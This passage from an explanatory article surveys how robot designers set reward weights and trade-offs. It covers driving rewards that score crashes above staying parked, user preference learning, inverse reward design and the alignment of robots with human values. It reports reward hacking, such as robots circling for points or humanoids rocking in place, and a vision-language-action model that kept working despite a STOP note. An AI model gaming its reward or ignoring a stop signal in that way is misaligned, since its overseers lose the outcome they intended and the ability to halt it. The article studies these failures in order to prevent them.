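With these numbers, the robot should never wake anyone to reach the charger. If the penalty were 0.5, the same night would score +0.5, which is better than doing nothing. If the charger then stood beside the bed, the robot would wake the sleeper every time it needed to charge.

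Knox and colleagues developed a test for such exchange rates and applied it to self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning and studied ten closely, often by writing to the researchers. For nine of those, they could estimate the total reward for three trips: one that succeeds, one that ends in a crash halfway, and one in which the car stays parked.

Staying parked should score higher than a certain crash, but in seven of the nine utility functions it scored lower. One of the seven came from the 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA driving simulator. As Knox and colleagues describe it, the car earned 1 point per metre of progress and lost 0.00002 points for a total wreck. On a one-kilometre route, a crash halfway scored about 501, a completed trip 1,003, and staying parked 0. A car maximizing this score would drive safely if it could, because completing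 the trip scores most, but it would set off even if it were sure to crash.

For the other two rewards, the researchers asked how much crash risk the car would accept in exchange for a completed trip. One of these was for a car turning at an intersection. It received −0.01 at each step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful turn took four seconds and that a parked car would wait for the full 20 seconds allowed:

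| Trip | Time penalty | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 × −0.01 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway | 10 × −0.01 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Staying parked | 100 × −0.01 | 0 | −1 |

If p is the chance of success, driving and staying parked are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835. The car would therefore accept a crash on about one trip in six. That is about five successful trips for each crash, plus half a trip before the crash itself. With a path of 20 metres, the car would be willing to drive with one collision every 0.11 kilometres.

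The time limit also affects this exchange rate. If the limit were 60 seconds and nothing else changed, staying parked would score −3, and the car would drive even if about 35 per cent of its trips ended in a crash.

The other reward set the strictest standard of the nine, at about one kilometre driven per collision. The researchers estimated that a driver could meet this standard while crashing 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Raising the intersection reward's standard even to that teenager's level of safety would require increasing the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000.

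These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and distances, and one of the nine tasks was a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't apply. But the gap is far too large for different assumptions to close. A huge penalty could teach a car that has just begun training never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car learns, or starting with a reasonably good policy.

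They also suggest valuing every outcome in money, so that the terms need no separate weights. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. But the amounts chosen can still be unreasonable. For example, the simulated electric truck's penalty for a collision might only be enough to repair a dented bumper.

The ten reward functions date from 2017 to 2020, so they reflect early research rather than the cars now on the road. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving researchers still paid too little attention to reward design. It listed conflicts between goals and differences in region and weather among the open challenges.

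### A proxy that the robot can satisfy without the goal

Designers often reward behaviour that usually accompanies success, because success is too rare for the robot to learn from. This is called *reward shaping*. Knox and colleagues found it in at least 13 of the 19 publications they examined. Some cars lost points for leaving the centre of the lane and others for changing lanes, although changing lanes may be the best way to avoid a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

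Better weights can't fully solve this problem. If saving fuel and avoiding collisions are both real goals, the right weights let a car raise its total utility by burning extra fuel to avoid a crash. But keeping to the centre of the lane has no value of its own, so a car that sacrifices a real goal for it makes the journey worse. The racing-game researchers reported that their car missed the best line for this reason.

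Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a robot collects a reward without doing what the designer wanted. A typical case is a robot that earns points for moving towards its destination but loses none for moving away, so it drives in circles. If the robot loses as many points for each metre it moves away as it earns for each metre it moves closer, a full circle earns zero points and the robot has no incentive to drive in circles.

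Even a direct measure of progress can mislead. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway to the destination with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 50 per cent progress, but most passengers would prefer the second.

Rewards for humanoid robots still have this weakness. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched simulated humanoids that had learned to walk or crawl. Nine of 67 policies earned more than 75 per cent of the standard reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that the learning algorithm wasn't to blame, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards, the other rocked in place, and both earned comparable rewards. Rocking in place clearly isn't walking, though two raters are too few to settle what counts as natural.

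### Weights that suit one setting

Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of designing rewards this way in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent's food was in one corner and its water in another. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its true score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it wasn't hungry.

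The participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Of the 30 final reward functions, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when food and water were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53 per cent) therefore failed to describe the task in general.

The main cause was that participants rated how good each situation was without considering how the rewards would add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these sensible-looking ratings is to stay at the water and drink forever.

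Suppose the food is nine steps away. The agent has only a 39 per cent chance of arriving before it becomes thirsty. If it arrives in time, it can eat for about ten steps, but then it has to walk back hungry and thirsty, losing 1 point per step. The agent earns about 4 points on the whole trip, but would earn about 8 by staying at the water for the same time. In the study, 83 per cent of participants rated situations in this way, and only 30 per cent mentioned the effect of accumulating rewards.

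Booth and colleagues also looked for *overfitting*, where a reward function works well only with a particular algorithm or particular settings. They tested 5,196 reward functions while varying how strongly the agent discounted later rewards and how fast it learned. The rankings of the reward functions were almost unrelated between settings, with correlations of 0.04 to 0.12. One reward function produced at most about 20,000 steps without hunger over all of training with a discount factor of 0.99, but at least 87,000 with a factor of 0.8.

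Of the 22 participants whose results allowed the test, 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted their rewards, meaning that one of their earlier attempts did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The test made overfitting fairly easy to find, because each person had several earlier attempts and the required margin was only about four steps per 200-step episode. The study also covered only one grid world. Its evidence on invalid rewards is stronger, because those rewards described the wrong task whichever algorithm was used.

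### Reward weights on current humanoids

Robots now work with many more than four reward values. According to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, the long lists usual for humanoids are hard to tune and often make learning fragile. Rewards published in 2026 vary widely in length:

- *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses four rewards and 12 penalties, with weights from 0.000025 to 10.
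- *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses eight terms. Five measure how closely the robot follows a reference motion, two are penalties, and one rewards it for staying "alive".
- *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) uses two rewards for following speed commands and two penalties for excessive motion. It can keep the list short partly because the robot has already learned a policy before this stage.

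The smallest weight in the first of these multiplies joint acceleration, which can reach hundreds of units.

*SSR* (2026) divides a longer list of terms into three groups, locomotion, foothold and style, with weights of 1.0, 0.25 and 0.2. A designer can then make style count for less by changing its group weight instead of every style term.

Designers still set many of these numbers by trial and error, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* says is nicknamed "graduate student descent". Trying every combination of three values for each of 16 weights would take 43 million training runs. With four weights, it would take 81 runs, or about 20 hours at 15 minutes per run. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* recommends short rewards partly because they allow quick searches like this. Its short reward worked with three learning algorithms, which is some evidence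 against overfitting.

The difficulty remains even when language models write and revise the rewards. Later revisions mostly adjust the weights, and the improvements soon shrink.

Designers also need a way to judge a reward before tuning it further. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how closely a reward's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's. This extends the comparison between crashing and staying parked from one pair of trips to many. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) applies the same approach to learning rewards as well as tuning them. The measure is only as reliable as the person's stated preferences, and it can't detect a problem that appears only in situations nobody has compared.

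### A written reward as evidence

If designers make these mistakes so often, a robot may do better not to take its reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. In the paper's example, the designer prefers dirt paths to grass and has never thought about lava. The written reward is not a reliable guide to lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive into it.

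The method assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the places where they tested the robot. By Bayes' rule,

P(intended | written) ∝ P(written | intended) × P(intended)

and the first factor on the right is larger when the written reward leads to better behaviour in those places:

P(written | intended) ∝ exp(βV)

Here V is the value of that behaviour, judged by the intended reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.

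Suppose the designer can write either "prefer dirt" or "prefer grass", and the right path is worth 3 points more than the wrong one. With β = 1, a designer who wants dirt writes "prefer dirt" with probability e³ / (e³ + 1), or about 95 per cent. A designer who wants grass writes "prefer dirt" by mistake about 5 per cent of the time. If both intentions were equally likely beforehand, a robot given "prefer dirt" can be about 95 per cent sure that the designer wants dirt. But it has learned nothing about lava, because the test garden had none and any value for lava would have led to the same path.

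The robot then has to plan with this uncertainty. Suppose crossing the lava could be worth −10, 0 or +10, all equally likely. The robot loses 5 points for travel on the direct route and 8 on the way round. Crossing the lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot consider the worst plausible reward. The direct route could score −15, compared with −8 for the way round, so the robot goes round.

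In simulations, this robot entered the lava much less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It also avoided a form of reward hacking. In training, two sensors always detected the target in the same place, but later one of them misidentified some lava as the target. The robot went to a place where both sensors detected the target.

In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. The method still worked well when the written reward used these numbers directly. It did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

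The method has several limits:

- A cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have liked, such as a pot of gold.
- Considering the worst case requires a reference point, because shifting the zero of the robot's measurements can change its choice. The average from the training environment worked best in these tests, but may not elsewhere.
- The robot has to solve many planning problems to interpret one reward, and the intended reward must be close to a weighted sum of things it can measure.

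Booth and colleagues see their study as support for inverse reward design, because many of their participants' rewards worked in some layouts but not in others. However, five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easier layouts. A robot that assumed those five were right for the test environment would have drawn the wrong conclusions about what their designers wanted.

### A separate reward for each environment

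A designer usually tries to find one set of weights that works in every test environment, and a change that fixes the robot's behavior in one environment can spoil it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes a method in which the designer writes a separate reward for each environment and inverse reward design is then used to combine them.

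Suppose a robot arm should keep away from a person, a vase and a table. In the first room, it behaves well if the weight on the person is more than twice the weight on the vase. In the second, the weight on the vase must be more than three times the weight on the table. In the third, the weight on the person must be less than ten times the weight on the table, or the arm can't get past. Weights of 8, 3.5 and 1 work in all three rooms, but the designer doesn't have to find them. They might choose weights of 100 and 10 for the person and vase in the first room, and 4 and 1 for the vase and table in the second. Averaging these numbers would be meaningless, so the method looks for rewards that give a high score to the behaviour each room's weights produce. It multiplies the evidence from the separate rooms and plans with the average of the plausible rewards.

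Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 online participants in a grid world and 60 who set four weights for a simulated seven-joint arm. The participants designed a separate reward for each environment and also the usual single reward for all of them. With separate rewards they took 51.4 per cent less time on average and rated the process 84.6 per cent higher for ease of use. The robot's *regret*, meaning how far its score in new environments fell short of the best possible, was 69.8 per cent lower.

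The gains were smaller in follow-up studies with a wider range of problems, at 25.7 per cent less time and 43.6 per cent less regret. The method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With only two, the trade-offs were easy with either method, and with all five, each environment was as hard as the whole problem. The saving in time was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

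The experiments were also easier than real design work because participants saw the path they were supposed to produce and only had to find weights for it. A real designer has to decide what the robot should do. The features were also fixed, so writing separate rewards can't reveal a goal that nobody has thought to measure.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a computer search for the environments most likely to expose a mistake in the reward, so that the designer can correct it before the robot goes into use. In tests with simulated designers, this worked better than picking environments at random or because they looked difficult. One useful environment was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the hand-written reward made the self-driving car crash.

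## Learning the trade-offs from people and from language

All these methods need somebody to write down weights or rewards. A user may not know how many percentage points of charge an apple is worth, yet find it easy to say which of two plans they prefer. A robot can infer the weights from such answers.

### Weights from comparisons

The usual model assumes that people tend to choose the plan with the higher utility, but make mistakes when the plans are close. The probability of choosing plan A over plan B is

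P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(A) − U(B)]))

This *logistic* formula is the softmax with two options. U is a weighted sum of the goals, and β measures how consistently the person chooses.

Suppose the kitchen robot has a weight of w on apples and 1 − w on charge, and thinks w could be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. It asks its owner whether she would rather have a full basket and an empty battery (plan A) or an empty basket and a full battery (plan B). The difference in utility is w − (1 − w), or 2w − 1. She picks the full basket. With β = 10, the robot updates its beliefs as follows:

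| Weight on apples | Belief before | Chance of picking the basket | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 0.8 | 33.3% | 99.8% | 66.5% |

The robot applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the second column by the third and rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent. Its average estimate of the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

To choose the next question, the robot can look for the largest expected *information gain*. This is its own uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the owner's weights. The second part is high when she would find the choice difficult. The table compares three possible questions, in bits:

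| Next question | Robot's uncertainty | Owner's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full basket or full battery, again | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Half a basket or full battery | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Two identical plans | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The second question is best because an owner with a weight of 0.5 would probably choose the battery, and one with a weight of 0.8 would probably choose the apples.

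A robot that considered only its own uncertainty would ask people to compare identical plans. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that an older method called volume removal has this flaw. In their example, a robot using it asks whether to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. They compared volume removal with information gain, using 15 people in simulations and 12 with a real robot, and participants found the information-gain questions easier. The robot can also accept "about equal" as an answer, and it should stop asking when the information from even the best question is not worth the burden of asking, such as the user's time.

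A robot can't learn everything about a user's preferences from these answers. The model assumes a weighted sum, so no series of answers could teach the hospital robot that its parcel and battery are complements. The plans' outcomes also involve no uncertainty, so weights that predict the answers well may still rank gambles wrongly.

### Comparisons with real users

Asking a user to compare routes can reveal a trade-off only if the scene contains it. If no route crosses grass, for example, the answers won't show how much the user minds grass. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the robot change the simulated environment as well as the routes. The robot draws several sets of weights from its current beliefs, plans the best route for each, and shows the user the most informative pair.

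They tested this with 25 participants, who answered six questions per task with each method. The table shows the median correlation between the learned rewards and the intended ones:

| Task | CRED | Random routes in random environments | Routes based on the robot's average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying coffee over a cluttered table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Delivering food through streets | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

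The researchers gave the participants preferences to express instead of asking for their own. In the delivery task, they told participants to avoid asphalt and mentioned that grass might use more energy, then scored the results against weights of −5 for asphalt and −2 for grass. The participants couldn't have known that ratio, so the method may not be responsible for all of the shortfall from a perfect correlation.

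Showing people more options at once can speed up learning. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts spent 21 minutes with each of two tools, one for comparing groups of robot behaviours and one for comparing pairs. Robots trained with the group tool earned 61 per cent more reward on average, although the experts found pairs easier to use.

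People also notice things that a written reward leaves out. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports that in some comparisons, most of its five volunteers preferred the movement that scored lower on the written reward, because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

Answering many questions exhausts some users. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis how a kitchen robot should move and communicate. Comparing every pair of settings would have taken 153 questions, and the participants got through about 41 in the 30 minutes allowed. Giving feedback in their own words took about six minutes and was much less tiring than the comparisons. A questionnaire took four minutes, but the participants found it more mentally and physically demanding than free feedback.

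Language models then turned the feedback into rules, such as keeping a medium distance by default and a larger one when approaching from the user's side. Participants generally approved of the result. However, the comparison method used a question for every pair, and a robot that chose its questions by information gain would have needed fewer.

### Demonstrations and corrections

A user can also show the robot what to do. Demonstrations contain more information than a single choice, but when there are several goals, they can leave it unclear how much the user cares about each one. Suppose someone guides a robot's arm as it carries coffee, and the cup passes a laptop at a different distance each time. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to control the distance.

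In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) model a demonstration as depending on each goal's weight multiplied by the attention the person paid to it. If that product is zero, the robot can't tell whether the person gave the goal no weight or paid it no attention. Their robot looks for goals on which the demonstrations vary widely, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations that take those goals into account. In tests with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than without it.

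A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the new demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it has learned about the goals people demonstrated well and relearns the others from scratch. Twelve participants answered ten questions per task, some with an explanation of which goal the robot was unsure about. Relearning the neglected goal and explaining the questions each made the learned reward more accurate, and combining them improved it further. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

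But when users attend to only one goal, the robot doesn't learn how to balance it against the others. If they consider only the distance to the laptop, they will always pick the path farther from it, and the robot can't learn when a shorter path would be worth passing closer to the laptop. In simulations with one neglected goal, the robot's performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the goal over the others, and another preferred to balance the goals themselves. Explanations therefore seem most useful for the first few questions, before the robot asks about trade-offs between all the goals.

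Corrections are a third source of information. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) treated a push from a person as evidence about what the person wants, whereas robots used to treat it as a disturbance to resist. If someone pushes the arm away from the laptop, they probably think the robot gives too little weight to avoiding the laptop.

The timing of a push is informative too. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned 876 corrections from 120 users into two kinds of comparison. One kind assumes that the corrected movement is better than the one the robot had planned, and it was particularly good for inferring the person's goal. The other assumes that the robot's behaviour was getting worse in the moments before the person stepped in, and it was particularly good for predicting when they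 would intervene. Using both worked well for each task, even with new users.

People can also correct a robot in words. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 participants typed corrections until a simulated robot matched a preference they had been given, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The paper's method learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence of corrections, while the competing methods got worse as they picked up irrelevant features.

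### Inconsistent answers and users who disagree

Some preferences look inconsistent only because the model is too simple. Shankar and colleagues describe a user who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent, because it might startle them. They present this as a case of preferences that go round in a circle, but a consistent ranking fits it:

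1. Slow and silent
2. Fast and talkative
3. Slow and talkative
4. Fast and silent

The user prefers the robot to be fast when it talks and silent when it is slow. If the robot learned the two preferences separately and added them, it would choose to be fast and silent, the combination this user likes least. Speed and talking therefore belong in one encoding space, as do visits by day and by night.

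Truly circular answers are harder to deal with. If a user prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the logistic model fits best when all three have the same utility. The robot then treats a firm but circular preference as indifference. It could instead ask the user about the contradiction, which may be a mistake or a sign that the choice depends on something the robot hasn't represented.

Combining answers from several users can produce a similar error. Suppose half of a robot's users put a weight of 0.8 on apples and the other half put 0.2. A single weight fitted to all their answers would be about 0.5. If the robot can score 1 on either goal alone or 0.6 on both, it will choose 0.6 on both, which is worth 0.6 to every user. With a separate weight for each group, the robot could give each group a plan worth 0.8.

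*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) proposes grouping users with similar preferences and learning a few representative rewards, because learning one for each person is unreliable when answers are few and noisy. This suits a manufacturer with thousands of robots in different homes. It doesn't help two people with opposite preferences who share one robot, since even Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's preferences should get.

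### From an instruction to weights

A user may prefer simply to tell the robot what to do. The system from Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues turns an instruction such as "Place the apples where they belong" into missions, weights and drives in three stages:

1. A language model restates the purpose precisely. If something is unclear, it asks the user, who decides when the description is right.
2. A second model divides the description into missions and gives each a weight.
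3. A third model writes a formula for each mission's drive.

The user can also supply a picture of the desired result. The robot has a built-in need for alignment, and the drive associated with that need makes the robot keep asking the user questions until the purpose is clear.

The researchers tested the system on three purposes: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets, and stacking cylinders by size. They wrote 15 vague instructions for each purpose and used software to measure how close in meaning the system's descriptions were to ideal ones. The instructions initially scored 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same meaning. Images raised the scores when there was no dialogue. Dialogue produced consistently high scores with or without images, but images reduced the average number of rounds from 4.5 to 3.

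These scores are weak evidence that the robot would do the right thing. A description that swapped left and right would probably still be very similar to the ideal one. The researchers also wrote the vague instructions themselves, so the test doesn't show how well ordinary users would cope with the dialogue.

An expert then checked the missions and drives. For stacking, the drives were invalid in 6 of 15 cases, which the researchers attribute to ambiguities that remained after the dialogue. Repeated runs produced essentially the same drives when a description was clear, but often produced different ones when it was ambiguous. The robot could use such differences as a sign that it should ask another question.

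In the 2026 tests, the method did very well at sorting but less well at stacking. An earlier version, tested only in simulation, showed the opposite pattern. *Motivational System for the Discovery of Missions in Autonomous Robots* (Cerdas-Vargas, Fallas-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) reports that 94 per cent of that version's individual drive formulas were valid for stacking, compared with 76 per cent for sorting cylinders. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2026 results, because a single bad formula may spoil a whole set, and it is too early to say which kinds of task suit the method.

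The final test used a robot that had to put a red cylinder in a box, and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials each, it consistently needed three or four steps, which was close to the minimum and fewer than a robot guided only by novelty needed. This shows that generated drives can guide learning, but the task involved almost no trade-off because the cylinder was either within reach or out of reach.

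### Weights that encode the order of steps

The list for arranging the apples does contain conflicts that the user never asked for. Its weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 follow the order of the steps, but they can reverse that order if the robot pursues the largest weighted drive, as the Baxter did. When the gripper is empty, the weighted drive to have the green apple in hand is at least 0.6. For the red apple it is 0.2 plus a fifth of the distance to the apple, which is normally less. The robot therefore starts with the green apple, although the description puts the red one first. This reversal is harmless with apples, but a robot that stacked cylinders this way would start with the smallest, which belongs on top.

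A bigger problem appears when the apples are in the right places. The robot has only one gripper, so it can't hold both apples, and the four drives can never all be zero. Suppose the sorted apples are 0.5 apart:

| Situation | Red in hand (weight 0.2) | Green in hand (0.6) | Placing drives | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper empty, above the green apple | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Holding the red apple | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
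| Holding the green apple | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

A robot that minimises the weighted total will never let go of the green apple. One that pursues the largest weighted drive will pick up the green apple, put it down to pick up the red one, and keep swapping them. Trials that end as soon as the apples are sorted would not reveal either behaviour. Checking that each drive can reach zero would also miss them, because the drives conflict only in combination.

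Holding an apple is a step towards what the user wants, so the drive to hold it should count only while that apple is on the wrong side. All four drives can then be zero at the end. Conditions like this one can also set the order of steps, so the weights can be used to represent importance. For example, they could determine which apple the robot should move if it has time for only one.

### When a general-purpose model controls the robot

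Some robots have no list of missions or weights. They are controlled by a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Suppose a user tells such a robot to clear the table quickly, and a written rule tells it to keep liquids away from the laptop. Neither sentence specifies how much extra time the robot should take to keep liquids ten centimetres farther from the laptop. That trade-off depends on what the network has learned from its training data, and possibly on the wording. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues object that such robots have no explicit representation of their goals, which makes them hard to interpret and regulate.

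*LIBERO-VIFO* (2026) provides some evidence on how these models handle conflicting instructions. It tested whether they follow visual cues such as written notes. On a real robot, the model π0.5 stacked cups when it was instructed to follow a note that described that task. When it was instructed to stack cups and an unauthorised note read STOP, it kept stacking them.

The model therefore behaved as though the user's instruction had priority over the note. That is desirable if the note is a prank, but less so if a technician left it because the arm is faulty. The model could read at least one note, so it probably didn't overlook this one. But it may have had little training in doing nothing, a weakness that *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) names in its title. *LIBERO-VIFO* also warns that this priority may not last as models get better at understanding what they see.

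Safety can depend on details that barely affect the movement. Handing over a knife takes much the same motion whether the recipient is an adult or a baby. *HazardArena* (2026) tests for this with pairs of scenes that have the same layout and require the same movements, but only one of which is safe. It also considers two remedies, and each puts the trade-off in a different place:

- A separate model checks for danger while the robot is working. This gives safety strict priority whenever the checker recognises a danger.
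- Further training on examples of refusals teaches the robot itself to turn down unsafe requests. The trade-off stays inside the network.

A third approach is constrained learning, which *HazardArena* attributes to a system called SafeVLA. This approach at least sets a limit that people can read and change.

Engineers can also estimate a network's exchange rates from its behaviour. They could show the robot many scenes in which a faster path passes closer to the laptop, record its choices, and fit weights with the logistic formula, as a robot does with a person's answers. These weights would apply only to scenes and wordings similar to those they tried.

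### Who selects and ranks the values

Comparisons and corrections reveal what a user prefers, which may not be what the robot ought to do. A user in a hurry might prefer a robot that passes very close to a neighbour's child. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier and colleagues want robots to be in line with people's values instead of just their preferences. They argue that full alignment is impossible in both theory and practice:

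1. Full alignment requires either a robot that is itself a moral agent, or a set of values with rules for ranking them that can guide it in any situation.
2. Building a moral agent is unrealistic, because it might require something like consciousness. Its values could also differ from ours.
3. A set of values faces four difficulties. Whoever chooses the values may not represent everyone. A short list leaves room for interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts. Values change over time. And engineers may be unable to teach the robot every value with all its exceptions.
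4. Alignment will therefore remain imperfect, and incidents will keep happening.

The first premise leaves out a robot that asks for help or stops when its values don't settle a question. Such a robot needs neither moral agency nor a complete ranking, but it must recognise when to ask.

The third premise is that the people who choose the values *may* leave someone out and that the engineers *may* fail. It follows only that the robot may be misaligned, not that alignment is impossible. The difficulties also differ in seriousness. If values change, people can update the robot, though it will be out of date for a while. Engineers' inability to determine the weights exactly matters only when the remaining uncertainty would affect a choice. In the hospital, any weight on time that favours the steep route leads to the same delivery.

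If two people's values require opposite actions in the same situation, no robot can do what both think is right. One such conflict is enough to make full alignment with everyone impossible, but it doesn't rule out full alignment with a single user about a narrow purpose, such as putting apples in a basket.

The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on impossibility, however. Van Lier and colleagues point out that a closely aligned robot may still do something unacceptable. It might agree with its owner on 999 decisions out of 1,000 and injure a child on the last. They suggest asking whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and set three conditions: the possible harm must be limited, there must be a public justification for accepting it, and people must be able to revise that judgement. A low probability isn't enough if the harm would be catastrophic or irreversible, and even a small risk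 is unacceptable if it falls unfairly on one group, such as workers.

One proposal divides the decisions among several groups. Developers test what the robot can do and document what they don't know. Experts on a particular setting, including ethicists and regulators, then decide whether the robot belongs there. If it does, the robot works in an organisation such as a museum or hospital, where the people affected determine which learned behaviours are permissible. The robot can move into private homes only after these stages, and individual users can then adapt it within those limits. In a utility function, the earlier groups would set constraints and the user would choose weights within them.

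This arrangement spreads authority across several groups, but someone still has to choose the experts and decide who counts as affected. The paper leaves open who would oversee the stages. The limits may also not suit the homes where they later apply. Museum staff and visitors could agree on how close a robot may come to a stranger, but they have little reason to consider whether it should wake a sleeping person to reach its charger.
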